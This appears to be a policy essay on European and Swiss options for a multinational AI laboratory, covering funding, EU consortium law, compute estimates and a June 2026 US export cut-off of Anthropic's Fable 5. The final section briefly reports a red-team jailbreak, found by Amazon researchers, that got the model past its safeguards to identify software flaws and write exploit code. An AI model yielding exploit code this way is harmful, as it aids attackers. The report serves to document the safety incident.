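Leicht argues that a project is not worth its cost unless it reaches the frontier. If the United States withholds its best models, a European model some months behind would be of little use, because economic and military advantage would depend on having the best systems. Europe would also find it harder to follow the frontier once outsiders could no longer see or use the leading models. If the United States keeps selling access, Europe can buy better models than it could build.

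Abecassis and colleagues believe that the investment would be worthwhile even if the partnership fell short. It would bring researchers home, produce good datasets, help governments learn to use and judge frontier systems, and give members more influence in negotiations over AI rules. They agree with Leicht that only a model competitive with the frontier would free members from dependency and weakness, but disagree about how valuable the other benefits are.

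Leicht's argument leaves out the cases between a complete lockout and reliable access. Suppose Washington usually allows exports but occasionally suspends them for a few weeks. A hospital or a bank would then want a fallback model, much as it keeps a generator for power cuts, and that model would not have to be as good as the one it normally uses. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is already marketing Large 4 to firms worried about losing access to closed models.

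Leicht grants that such models are useful and would encourage middle powers to support them through ordinary economic policy. But a backup does not require a large coalition. A single French company has already built Mistral Large 4, and the 3,800 chips behind it would cost less than $400 million at Leicht's prices for chips and data centres. Firms can also download a Chinese open model for free, if their security departments allow it.

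The Blueprint is therefore in a difficult position, because a fallback model costs too little to need a coalition, while a frontier model may cost more than a coalition would pay. A project costing, say, $50 billion could still be worthwhile if it raised Europe from Mistral's level to that of the best Chinese models, or did research that companies neglect. But its supporters would have to defend it on those grounds and could not promise members independence from the United States.

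### Why Europe would be the core

Leicht calls Europe the obvious starting point because it is the largest established bloc and has an unrivalled industrial and fiscal base. The EU's economy is worth roughly $20 trillion a year, and those of Canada and Australia together about $4 trillion. If all the members shared the $500 billion in proportion to the size of their economies, each would pay about 0.5 per cent of its national income a year for four years. Without the EU, Canada and Australia would each have to pay about 3 per cent a year, which is more than many countries spend on defence.

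Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia could in theory form a coalition without the EU and fund the project with about 1 per cent of their combined income each year. But the coalition would depend on the three countries that Leicht considers least likely to join, and it would lack the Dutch chipmaking machines needed to make its protection against coercion credible.

The Blueprint relies on Europe for computing power, since nearly all the computers it lists belong to the EU or its member states. This partly reflects the plan's origins. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) names institutions in France, Germany, Sweden and Britain among its developers, along with Mila, a Canadian AI institute. A group in Tokyo might have started with Japanese supercomputers and Korean memory chips instead.

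Neither argument shows that Europe would be good at leading the project. Leicht says Europe lacks the two assets that matter most, a frontier laboratory and enough compute to train a frontier model, and accuses the Commission of repeatedly weakening ideas until they are no longer ambitious. Broadband Breakfast reported that at the May 2026 panel, Leicht also said American companies readily make speculative investments, while European projects depend on public money and cautious investors.

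If the EU, Canada and Australia paid in proportion to their economies, the EU would provide about $415 billion of the $500 billion and would expect a proportionate say. Canada and Australia would then face much the same problem as the outside members of CFG's laboratory. Giving each of the three an equal vote would solve that, but European taxpayers might object to paying five-sixths of the cost for a third of the votes. The EU also has no treasury that could provide this much money, so most of it would have to come from national governments. A change of government in Paris or Berlin could therefore do as much damage to the coalition as an American offer to Canberra.

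## The European Future AI Initiative of December 2026

European governments have now founded a laboratory, but it is much smaller than anything CFG, Abecassis and colleagues or Leicht had in mind. On 2 December 2026, at a technology summit in Paris, seven EU states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). EFAI is to be a non-profit research laboratory based on open science, the practice of publishing results for anyone to use. It is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

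EFAI is starting with more than €1 billion, according to the Élysée, the French president's office. Private partners have pledged €800 million of that over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

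Spread over five years, €1 billion is €200 million a year, about 2% of what CFG's laboratory would spend. If staff cost €500,000 each per year, as CFG assumed, the whole amount would pay for 400 people. At the salaries in Leicht's budget, it would pay for fewer than 50. At an assumed rental price of €2 per GPU-hour, the public computing time is worth roughly another €200 million a year.

Both named partners also have business with Europe's public computing programme. Rißka reported in *LUMI AI Factory* that AMD's chips will power a large French machine and the LUMI AI Factory, a €388 million supercomputer due in 2027. Schwarz Digits is competing to build one of the EU's gigafactories, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. This is not improper, but companies that provide most of the cash may well prefer research that suits their chips and data centres.

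### A year of delay

EFAI almost certainly grew out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which has the same initials. The European Commission announced that initiative in October 2025 and launched it a month later at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, according to its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. France and Germany backed it, and like EFAI it was to be a non-profit venture with public and private money. CFG welcomed the plan in *Frontier AI initiative* and expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026.

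Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported in February that the initiative's funding, location and leadership were undecided. The initiative launched at least eight months late. At CFG's growth rate, the cost of a leading training run would have risen by about 80 per cent in those eight months.

EFAI now has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). It still needs a legal form. The founders have chosen the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), the form that CFG's comparison left out, but the Commission has to approve each EDIC.

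Approval can take less than four months. Four states applied for a consortium on digital commons, such as open-source software, on 8 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2025/2170* (2025), and the Commission set it up on 29 October. A blockchain consortium was approved eleven months after its founders' first step recorded in the Commission's *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2024/1432* (2024). If EFAI's founders had applied on the day of the launch, they would have a consortium in late March 2027 at the faster pace, or in November at the slower one. The Commission has promised to fast-track this approval, so a spring start is possible, though EFAI would also need a director and staff by then.

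### Beyond large language models

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are built on large language models, which learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in enormous quantities of text. The Élysée presents EFAI as an attempt to go beyond these models, with projects that take too long for venture capital and need more computing and engineering than a university has.

The internal document that Bertuzzi saw in February listed four possible areas:

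- reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards for good results
- agentic AI, which carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision
- physical AI, which controls robots and other machines
- world models, which predict how a situation will change, so that a system can test a plan before acting on it

For example, a language model can describe how to clear a table, but a robot doing the job also needs to predict that a full glass will spill if it tilts. A world model could learn this from video and from the robot's own mistakes. The robot could then use the model to compare several ways of lifting the glass without breaking any glasses. If the method worked, a start-up could turn it into a product, which is how EFAI hopes to benefit European industry.

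It makes sense for a small laboratory to avoid the most expensive contest in AI, but EFAI would still have competitors in these fields. The leading American companies already use reinforcement learning heavily and sell agents, and Google DeepMind has worked on world models for years. EFAI's advantage would have to be patience, since it could spend five years on an idea that a company would drop after one. It could also study agents by building them on an existing open model instead of training its own.

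Other European projects are pursuing language models. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026) reported that the EU is backing EUROPA, an open frontier model in all 24 official EU languages. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a competition meant to produce three frontier laboratories. The European Commission's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* describes another project to train a frontier model, through a research call for 2027. EFAI can therefore leave language models to others, but all of these projects, including EFAI, will be recruiting from the same small group of people.

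### What 100 million GPU-hours could train

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours is the work of about 11,400 chips running without pause. It is also 3.6 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by a single chip. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100 in the number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 per cent of that speed. The yearly total is then:

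3.6 × 10¹¹ seconds × 10¹⁵ operations × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

The result depends heavily on which computers the governments provide:

| Top speed of each chip, in operations a second | Average share of top speed | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × 10¹⁵, typical of Europe's older public machines | 30% | 0.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10¹⁵, about an Nvidia H100 | 40% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 × 10¹⁵, about a Blackwell chip | 40% | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |

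On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. On the middle assumption, EFAI would therefore have more than enough compute for one such training run every year.

That is a surprisingly strong position for a project with the equivalent of 11,400 chips, far fewer than the 3 million Leicht wanted. But that one run would take most of EFAI's computing hours and leave too few for experiments and failed runs. If EFAI used a fifth of its compute for the final run, that run would get about 0.3 × 10²⁶ operations. EFAI would also have no compute left to serve users, though a research laboratory would not need many users.

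The computing hours may not be available in one place at one time either. A company in a hurry would want to finish training in about three months, which would take about 46,000 chips working together, almost twice as many as the German supercomputer Jupiter has. To train on Jupiter, EFAI would have to take over the whole machine for nearly six months, and the German scientists who use it for climate models or drug research would have good reason to object.

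The larger obstacle is knowing how to use the chips efficiently. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. If Anthropic's methods got three times as much out of each operation, EFAI would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match a model that Anthropic trained with 10²⁶. Mistral's experience suggests that such a gap exists. Large 4 still trails the leading models, even though Mistral's engineers had trained several large models before and, on the table's assumptions, the chips they used have about two-thirds of EFAI's planned computing power.

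For the research EFAI plans, however, 100 million GPU-hours is generous. It could be enough for about 140 experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, with each experiment using about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Few university groups can run even one experiment of that size. A researcher in Toronto or Seoul might find the chance to do so more attractive than another language model project.

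### Which countries could join

Decision 2022/2481, the EU law on these consortia (EDICs), allows non-EU countries to become members but makes it much easier for EU states. Any EU state can join an existing EDIC at any time, on fair and reasonable terms, if it contributes money or something else of value. An EU state that contributes nothing can still become an observer by notifying the consortium. So Malta could join EFAI by right, while Canada would first need the founders to write statutes that admit non-EU countries.

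Canada would then have to meet two conditions. First, it would have to be an associated country in an EU programme that supports Europe's digital transformation and that the Commission manages directly. The law does not list these programmes, but Horizon Europe, which Canada pays into, probably counts because it funds a good deal of digital research. Second, Canada's participation would have to be necessary to help achieve the EU's digital goals. On a broad reading, any country with good researchers and spare chips could meet this test, but only benefits to Europe count.

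These conditions exclude the United States and China for now, because neither is associated with such a programme. American companies could still join if the statutes allow private entities to become members.

The EU states must jointly hold a majority of the votes in the assembly of members, which sets the budget and appoints the director, however much outsiders pay. Suppose the seven founding EU states have one vote each, and Canada, Britain, Norway, AMD and Schwarz Digits join with one vote each. The seven could then win any simple-majority vote by 7 to 5 if they voted together. If Italy disagreed with the other six, those six would need one vote from outside. If the statutes required a two-thirds majority, or 8 votes out of 12, even all seven together would need an outside vote. The founders could therefore give outsiders real influence over the most important decisions without breaking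 the law.

Companies and foreign governments would have to share a minority of the votes. The private partners are providing most of EFAI's initial cash, so they may expect a large share of those votes. The law would even allow a German supermarket group to have more votes in EFAI than the Canadian government.

The consortium's legal seat must be in an EU state that contributes to it, which rules out Geneva, London and Montreal. EU law and the host country's law govern how it works, and the host country's law determines which courts hear disputes, except for disputes reserved for the EU's Court of Justice. These rules would not stop EFAI from opening a branch in Montreal, though Canada might reasonably want more than that.

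The Commission has no general vote in the assembly, but it can veto decisions on anything paid for by the EU programmes it manages. If Canada and EFAI planned a robotics project with a grant from one of these programmes, the Commission could block it even if every member supported it. The Commission can also object to amendments to the statutes that would break the EDIC law. But the members write and amend the statutes themselves, whereas EU governments can rewrite the founding law of a Joint Undertaking without asking its foreign members. This gives foreign members somewhat better protection than CFG's 2025 plan did.

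Members could also escape the EDIC rules by winding up the consortium and transferring its activities to another legal entity. EFAI could start under EU law and later move its staff, computers and research into a treaty organisation, much as CERN's provisional council gave way to a permanent one. But the EU states would have to vote to give up their guaranteed majority. They might do so to get Japanese or British money for a much bigger laboratory, though they seem to have little reason to at EFAI's present size.

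So the law leaves the choice to the founders, who have sent mixed signals. The announcement of the Frontier AI Initiative, which CFG quotes, referred to "European and international partners", investors and philanthropies. CFG took this as openness to countries outside Europe and suggested Canada, Switzerland and Britain. But a partner can be a donor or a university with no vote. The Commission invited Europe's AI developers, investors and industry to its April 2026 expert forum on the initiative. The founders and the countries that plan to provide computing time are all EU members.

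EFAI's small size makes it less worth joining but easier to open to new members. Joining would be cheap. A country that covered a tenth of EFAI's €200 million a year would pay €100 million over five years, almost exactly the contribution to Horizon Europe that CFG cites for Canada. Existing members would also have less reason to worry about a newcomer leaking secrets, because EFAI does not plan to guard a frontier model.

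### Sovereignty and open science

The launch announcement promised both to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty and to practise open science, but those aims can conflict. If EFAI published a better way to train robots, American and Chinese companies could read the paper on the same day as European ones. The American and Chinese companies could test the method with far more chips and might well bring a product to market first.

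The founders could reply that openness is a form of independence. The US government can order a company to cut off a service, but it cannot delete a published method or a model that a hospital in Warsaw has already downloaded. Europe would also keep advantages that publishing does not give away, such as researchers who know why other approaches failed and start-ups near the laboratory. I think this reply works if sovereignty means being able to carry on without foreign permission, but not if it means having something that rivals lack.

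Start-ups sharpen the conflict, because an investor who puts €50 million into a company from EFAI will want to know what stops competitors from copying its technology. The laboratory could patent the method or delay publication, but its science would then be less open. An EDIC's statutes must contain rules on intellectual property, and those rules will show which aim the founders put first. The law encourages private contributors to support open access to results, but specifically for the benefit of people and businesses in the EU.

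An outside government could read EFAI's published results without joining, as it can with CERN's. Membership would add computing time and a say in what EFAI studies, which are useful to a country with good researchers and few chips. But a Canadian minister might struggle to justify using taxpayers' money to help create start-ups in Munich unless some could be in Canada.

The politics around the launch favoured European sovereignty. At the end of the Paris summit, French president Emmanuel Macron said Europe "can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. A project meant to reduce dependence on the United States and China may attract other countries that also want to be less dependent on them, but it will do little to persuade Washington or Beijing that Europe is neutral.

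### Gigafactories and RAISE

The EU's planned gigafactories have moved in the same direction. When Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025, she called the plan "akin to a CERN for AI" and promised to work with partners (EUbusiness, 2025). By July 2026, when the EU invited bids for seven gigafactories to be running by mid-2028, it was presenting them as sovereign infrastructure, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). European AI companies had pressed for this in March in European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). Foreign suppliers are still welcome, and the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the builders could get chips, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. A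 Canadian university would find it harder to take part, and would most likely do so as a partner in a European project or as an ordinary paying customer.

RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) should be easier for outsiders to use. It is a scheme to coordinate and fund AI research, and the Commission has opened a pilot that supports fundamental work on AI itself. The money comes through Horizon Europe, so researchers in associated countries can normally apply alongside those in the EU, although the Commission can restrict sensitive calls. Access therefore depends more on whether a researcher's government has an agreement with the EU than on the quality of the proposal, and such agreements can lapse.

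## Switzerland: shut out of EU programmes and a possible host itself

Switzerland lost its association with the EU's research programme in 2021 after a dispute that was not about research. For seven years the two sides had negotiated a framework agreement on how Switzerland would adopt EU market law and who would settle disputes. On 26 May 2021 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, broke off the talks, mainly over wage protection and the rights of EU citizens living in Switzerland. That summer the Commission began treating Switzerland as a non-associated country in Horizon Europe, the research programme for 2021 to 2027.

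### Four years outside Horizon Europe

Swiss researchers could no longer receive EU money directly or lead international consortia, according to Informat.ro, a Romanian news site. They could still join projects led by others, with the Swiss government paying their share. They also lost access to the European Research Council's grants for individual scientists, which many regard as the most prestigious in Europe, unless they moved to a university in a participating country.

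The Swiss government replaced much of the money, but SERI, the state secretariat for research, expected requests for projects from 2021 to 2024 to exceed the available funds (*Status update*, 2025). In June 2025 the Federal Council added 75 million francs, and officials ranked the outstanding requests by priority.

Switzerland rejoined Horizon Europe in 2025 after missing four of the programme's seven years. Negotiators finished a new package of agreements with the EU on 20 December 2024, and the same day the Commission opened almost all Horizon Europe calls to Swiss applicants from 1 January 2025. The two sides signed the research agreement on 10 November 2025 and backdated it to the start of that year. According to the Swiss government's *Switzerland and EU sign agreement on Swiss participation in EU programmes* (2025), the country now also belongs to Digital Europe, an EU programme for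 computing and digital skills, and has a voice in the committees that discuss the programmes. Switzerland had also lost full access to Horizon Europe's predecessor in 2014, after Swiss voters backed limits on immigration, and regained it in 2017.

Britain had a similar experience after Brexit. Its trade deal with the EU in December 2020 came with draft terms for joining Horizon Europe, but the Commission refused to complete them during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. In 2022 the European Research Council told grant winners in Britain to move to an eligible country or give up the grant, while the British government promised to fund those who stayed. Britain and the EU settled the Northern Ireland dispute in February 2023, and Britain joined Horizon Europe in January 2024, three years late.

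The Swiss agreement is still provisional. It is part of the wider package, which still needs approval from the Swiss parliament and probably from Swiss voters. The upper house backed the package by 29 votes to 15 in September 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026), and a committee of the European Parliament supported it the same month (Swissinfo, *EU parliament committee backs Swiss-EU treaty package*, 2026). The lower house set aside six days to debate it in a session that ends on 18 December.

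Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that one committee wants an optional referendum on the EU deals, which takes place only if 50,000 voters or eight cantons ask for it and needs only a majority of votes nationwide. Another committee wants a mandatory referendum, which would also need a majority of the cantons. Small rural cantons, many of them sceptical of the EU, would then count for as much as Zurich. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, warned in Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* that Switzerland could be back where it was in 2021 if the package fails.

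### Research the EU keeps for itself

The EU can close individual research calls even to countries it is on good terms with. Under Article 22(5) of the regulation that set up Horizon Europe, the Commission can limit a call to organisations in EU states, or in EU states and associated countries that it names, if the research affects the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. In exceptional cases, it can also exclude an EU-based company controlled by owners in a non-associated country.

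The restriction applies to individual calls, so a country can pay its full contribution and still lose access to the research it cares about most. In 2021 the Commission proposed keeping Britain, Switzerland and Israel out of some calls on quantum technology and space, over the objections of several EU governments.

When Switzerland returned to EU programmes, it had to pass a separate assessment before its researchers could apply for the 2025 calls on AI, quantum technology, communication networks and sensitive space research. The Commission gave its approval on 28 April 2025, almost four months after the general reopening. The terms of December 2024 had also reserved Digital Europe's work on cybersecurity and semiconductors for EU states and, to a limited extent, members of the European Economic Area. Both subjects would be central to an AI laboratory that had to protect its models and buy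 its own chips.

### The view from Ottawa or Tokyo

Years of close cooperation did not protect Britain or Switzerland from losing access to EU research programmes. In both cases the Commission used access as leverage in a dispute about something else, and restored it once the dispute was over. A non-EU country such as Canada would therefore want an AI laboratory's founding agreement to say that members cannot lose access because of an unrelated dispute.

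The risk is probably lower for Canada or Japan than it was for Switzerland. The Swiss economy depends on many agreements with the EU that constantly need updating, which creates frequent occasions for conflict. Canada and Japan also have trade agreements with the EU, but they don't adopt EU market law or let EU citizens settle freely. Switzerland also ended the talks itself in 2021, and the Commission could fairly say that it had never promised full access without a wider settlement.

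But exclusion from a shared AI laboratory would do more damage than exclusion from a grant programme. The Swiss government could replace a lost grant with its own money, but if a Japanese ministry had built its services on a shared model and then lost access, no Japanese grant could replace that model quickly. The strategic-research rule is the larger worry, because its wording would easily cover a model that was good at finding software flaws, and the Commission could restrict access without any dispute.

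Switzerland now meets the first condition for joining EFAI because it is associated with both Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, but the founders would still have to admit it. A Swiss finance minister might reasonably wait for the referendum before committing money.

### A host outside the EU

A laboratory in Geneva would avoid some of these problems. If governments founded it by treaty and funded it directly, as with CERN, the Commission could not use Horizon Europe's rules to exclude anyone. Switzerland can also grant an international organisation immunity from Swiss courts and exemption from Swiss taxes under its Host State Act of 2007. The laboratory should not rely on EU grants for its core budget, however, because Switzerland's disputes with Brussels could put them at risk.

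The most obvious difference between Switzerland and a host in the EU is Swiss neutrality. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* says that neutrality has been in the constitution since 1848 and that international law guarantees it. In practice the legal duty is fairly narrow. Switzerland does not join military alliances or take part in wars between other states, but it can trade, impose sanctions and choose its partners.

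Geneva also has the institutions an international project would need around it. The United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU) and the International Organization for Standardization have their headquarters there, and diplomats from nearly every country already live in the city. CERN is on its outskirts. The Federal Council has approved 269 million francs to strengthen the city's role in international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025).

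Switzerland also has a respectable amount of public computing. Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano, has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme led by the federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne (ETH and EPFL). Running continuously, 10,000 chips would provide about 88 million GPU-hours a year, close to the 100 million that seven EU states and their partners have planned for EFAI. But climate scientists, physicists and others share the machine. EPFL's *4th Call for Large Projects* puts the Swiss AI Initiative's previous round of large projects at 8.5 million GPU-hours, less than a tenth of those 88 million.

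### Apertus and ICAIN

Researchers used Alps to train Apertus, a language model released in September 2025. Its developers publish the weights, code, data recipe and training steps so others can check or repeat the work. In Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025), the ETH computer scientist Mennatallah El-Assady says the model covers more than a thousand languages, respects website owners' requests not to use their data, and is free for companies and researchers to adapt.

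Apertus is far from the frontier. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a sixteenth of 10²⁶, the level below which Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models. Still, Apertus has been useful to people outside Switzerland. AI Singapore, a national research programme, is working with the Swiss team on models for Southeast Asian languages, and it didn't need a seat on a Swiss board to do so.

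Switzerland also has a scheme for sharing computers across borders, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). The ITU report called this decentralised network a "CERN for AI". ETH Zurich (2024) announced it in January 2024 with the Swiss foreign ministry, EPFL, the Swiss supercomputing centre, the European research network ELLIS, Data Science Africa and Finland's CSC, which hosts the LUMI supercomputer. Scientists propose a project, receive only the resources they cannot get elsewhere, and must make the results public. The first projects included work on African agriculture.

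A team in Uganda that wants to recognise crop diseases from photographs might have the pictures and know the plants but lack a large computer. ICAIN can match such a team with computing time in Lugano or Finland and with engineers who know how to use the machines. This is valuable and cheap, and no government has to give up control. It is also very different from CERN, which has a shared budget and a common programme.

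Money has been ICAIN's main difficulty. Its founders meant to have its structures in place by 2025, but in July 2025 the Swiss official Bernard Maissen said it still had to be institutionalised. At the same event Mary-Anne Hartley, who leads two of its medical and humanitarian projects, compared ICAIN to CERN and said that many participants worked out of goodwill. She said that only a lack of funding was stopping the work from growing. ICAIN would be a modest foundation for a laboratory that might need billions, since it already has trouble paying its staff.

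### The 2027 summit

Switzerland will take on its largest role in AI diplomacy so far when it hosts the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summit is the fifth in a series of government summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, is leading the preparations as the government's delegate. According to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), officials said they chose the summit's name to reflect inclusivity and neutrality.

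GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions on the summit, and the advice is also relevant to a laboratory. Most of the submissions probably came from people sympathetic to the idea of a Swiss role. Contributors thought Switzerland's advantage was in bringing others together and producing practical tools, and saw little chance of competing on scale. Some pointed out that the country lacks AI computing certified for private or regulated work, so a hospital could not simply move its patient data to the Alps supercomputer.

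One submission argued that Swiss neutrality would be credible only if Switzerland also engaged with China. Another proposed that Switzerland offer remote attestation, in which a chip produces a signed proof of what software it is running. An inspector abroad could use these proofs to check that a data centre was running an approved program. This is close to the broker's role that CFG wants for Europe. Switzerland would not need to own a frontier model, but both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

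### Neutral, but with sanctions

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted most of the EU's sanctions. The Federal Council considers this compatible with neutrality, and it is right under the narrow legal definition. But in August 2022 the Russian foreign ministry refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

More than 70 per cent of Swiss voters and every canton rejected a return to stricter neutrality in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). The popular initiative would have banned sanctions on countries at war, except those of the United Nations and measures to stop others evading sanctions. It would also have curbed cooperation with NATO (Ruberry, *Swiss vote down neutrality measures*, 2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis,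 said the country remained neutral and would keep deciding on sanctions case by case.

The difficulty for a Chinese government considering a laboratory in Geneva is that Switzerland decides case by case whether to follow EU sanctions. If China went to war over Taiwan, Bern could adopt the EU's sanctions, and Chinese engineers might lose access to the laboratory's computers. Russia has lost trust in Switzerland, but Beijing has some reason to think the Swiss are more flexible than the EU. Bern did not follow Brussels in sanctioning Chinese officials over Xinjiang in 2021, and American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva for trade talks in May 2025.

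The host's neutrality would protect only part of the project. CERN's founders chose Switzerland partly because it was neutral, but CERN's member states still ended cooperation with Russia. Similarly, a treaty could place an AI laboratory in a neutral country but let a council of American allies make every important decision.

### Money and chips

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the summit's main event will cost about 6 million francs. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, was confident of success even with a rather small budget. That is enough for a conference, but a laboratory on CFG's scale would cost about 5,000 times as much.

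Switzerland could not buy the right to host as Europe did with ITER. At ITER's host share, it would owe about €14 billion over three years, or roughly 5 per cent of federal spending each year. Under CERN's formula, which charges the host no premium, the Swiss share would be closer to 4 per cent of the project's budget, or about €400 million a year. Switzerland could afford that, but other governments would have to pay nearly all the cost of a laboratory outside their own countries, while a rival French or German bid might include billions in funding.

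Chips are a more awkward problem, because Switzerland depends on American ones and is not a formal US ally. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen close partners, including France, Germany, Britain and Japan, could buy almost freely. Switzerland was in the middle tier, which capped each country at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. Alps would have fitted easily under that cap, but the 200,000 more powerful superchips in CFG's budget would have exceeded it many times over.

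Neutrality alone does not explain the Swiss ranking, since neutral Ireland was in the top tier while Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so the cap never applied. But for four months a laboratory in Geneva faced the prospect of much tighter limits than one across the border in France, and a later American government could introduce similar tiers.

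### Has Bern asked to host?

In 2025 Rösti's ministry told Swissinfo that there were "no concrete discussions" about joining or hosting a European CERN for AI, though it was generally open to such cooperation. A Commission spokeswoman said that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the comparison with CERN was symbolic. But Max Reddel of CFG thought Switzerland was still in contention, because the EU had not yet chosen any sites.

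The Swiss government's plans for the summit, published in August 2026, mention partnerships and joint initiatives but do not propose a laboratory. The most explicit Swiss offer of neutral AI research has come from Lab42, a private venture that the neuroscientist Pascal Kaufmann opened in Davos in 2022 to pursue human-level AI. The town's mayor told Swissinfo that the world needed a third pole of research belonging to neither a corporation nor a state. Only the federal government could commit Switzerland to a treaty, however, and it has so far preferred to host meetings between governments.

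## Europe's dependence on the United States: the June 2026 model cut-off

In June 2026 the US government extended its export controls from chips to AI models. It barred foreigners from using two new models and made no exception for allies. Nobody in Europe could use Fable 5 for 19 days.

### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems to block requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defence against cyberattacks.

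Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. Late in the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

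Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

Anthropic thought the order was excessive. It tested weaker models on the same task, and several, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If those tests are right, other models could give hackers nearly everything the order denied them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before Congress in July, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

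Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, which Anthropic described as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos 5 for its foreign partners at that point, so Americans regained the more sensitive model before Europeans, although both had lost it at the same time.

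In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company also trained a new safeguard that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and promised government testers early access to its most advanced models.

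### A private letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no guaranteed say.

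The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule meant to keep American exports away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm says nobody had previously used these grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world.

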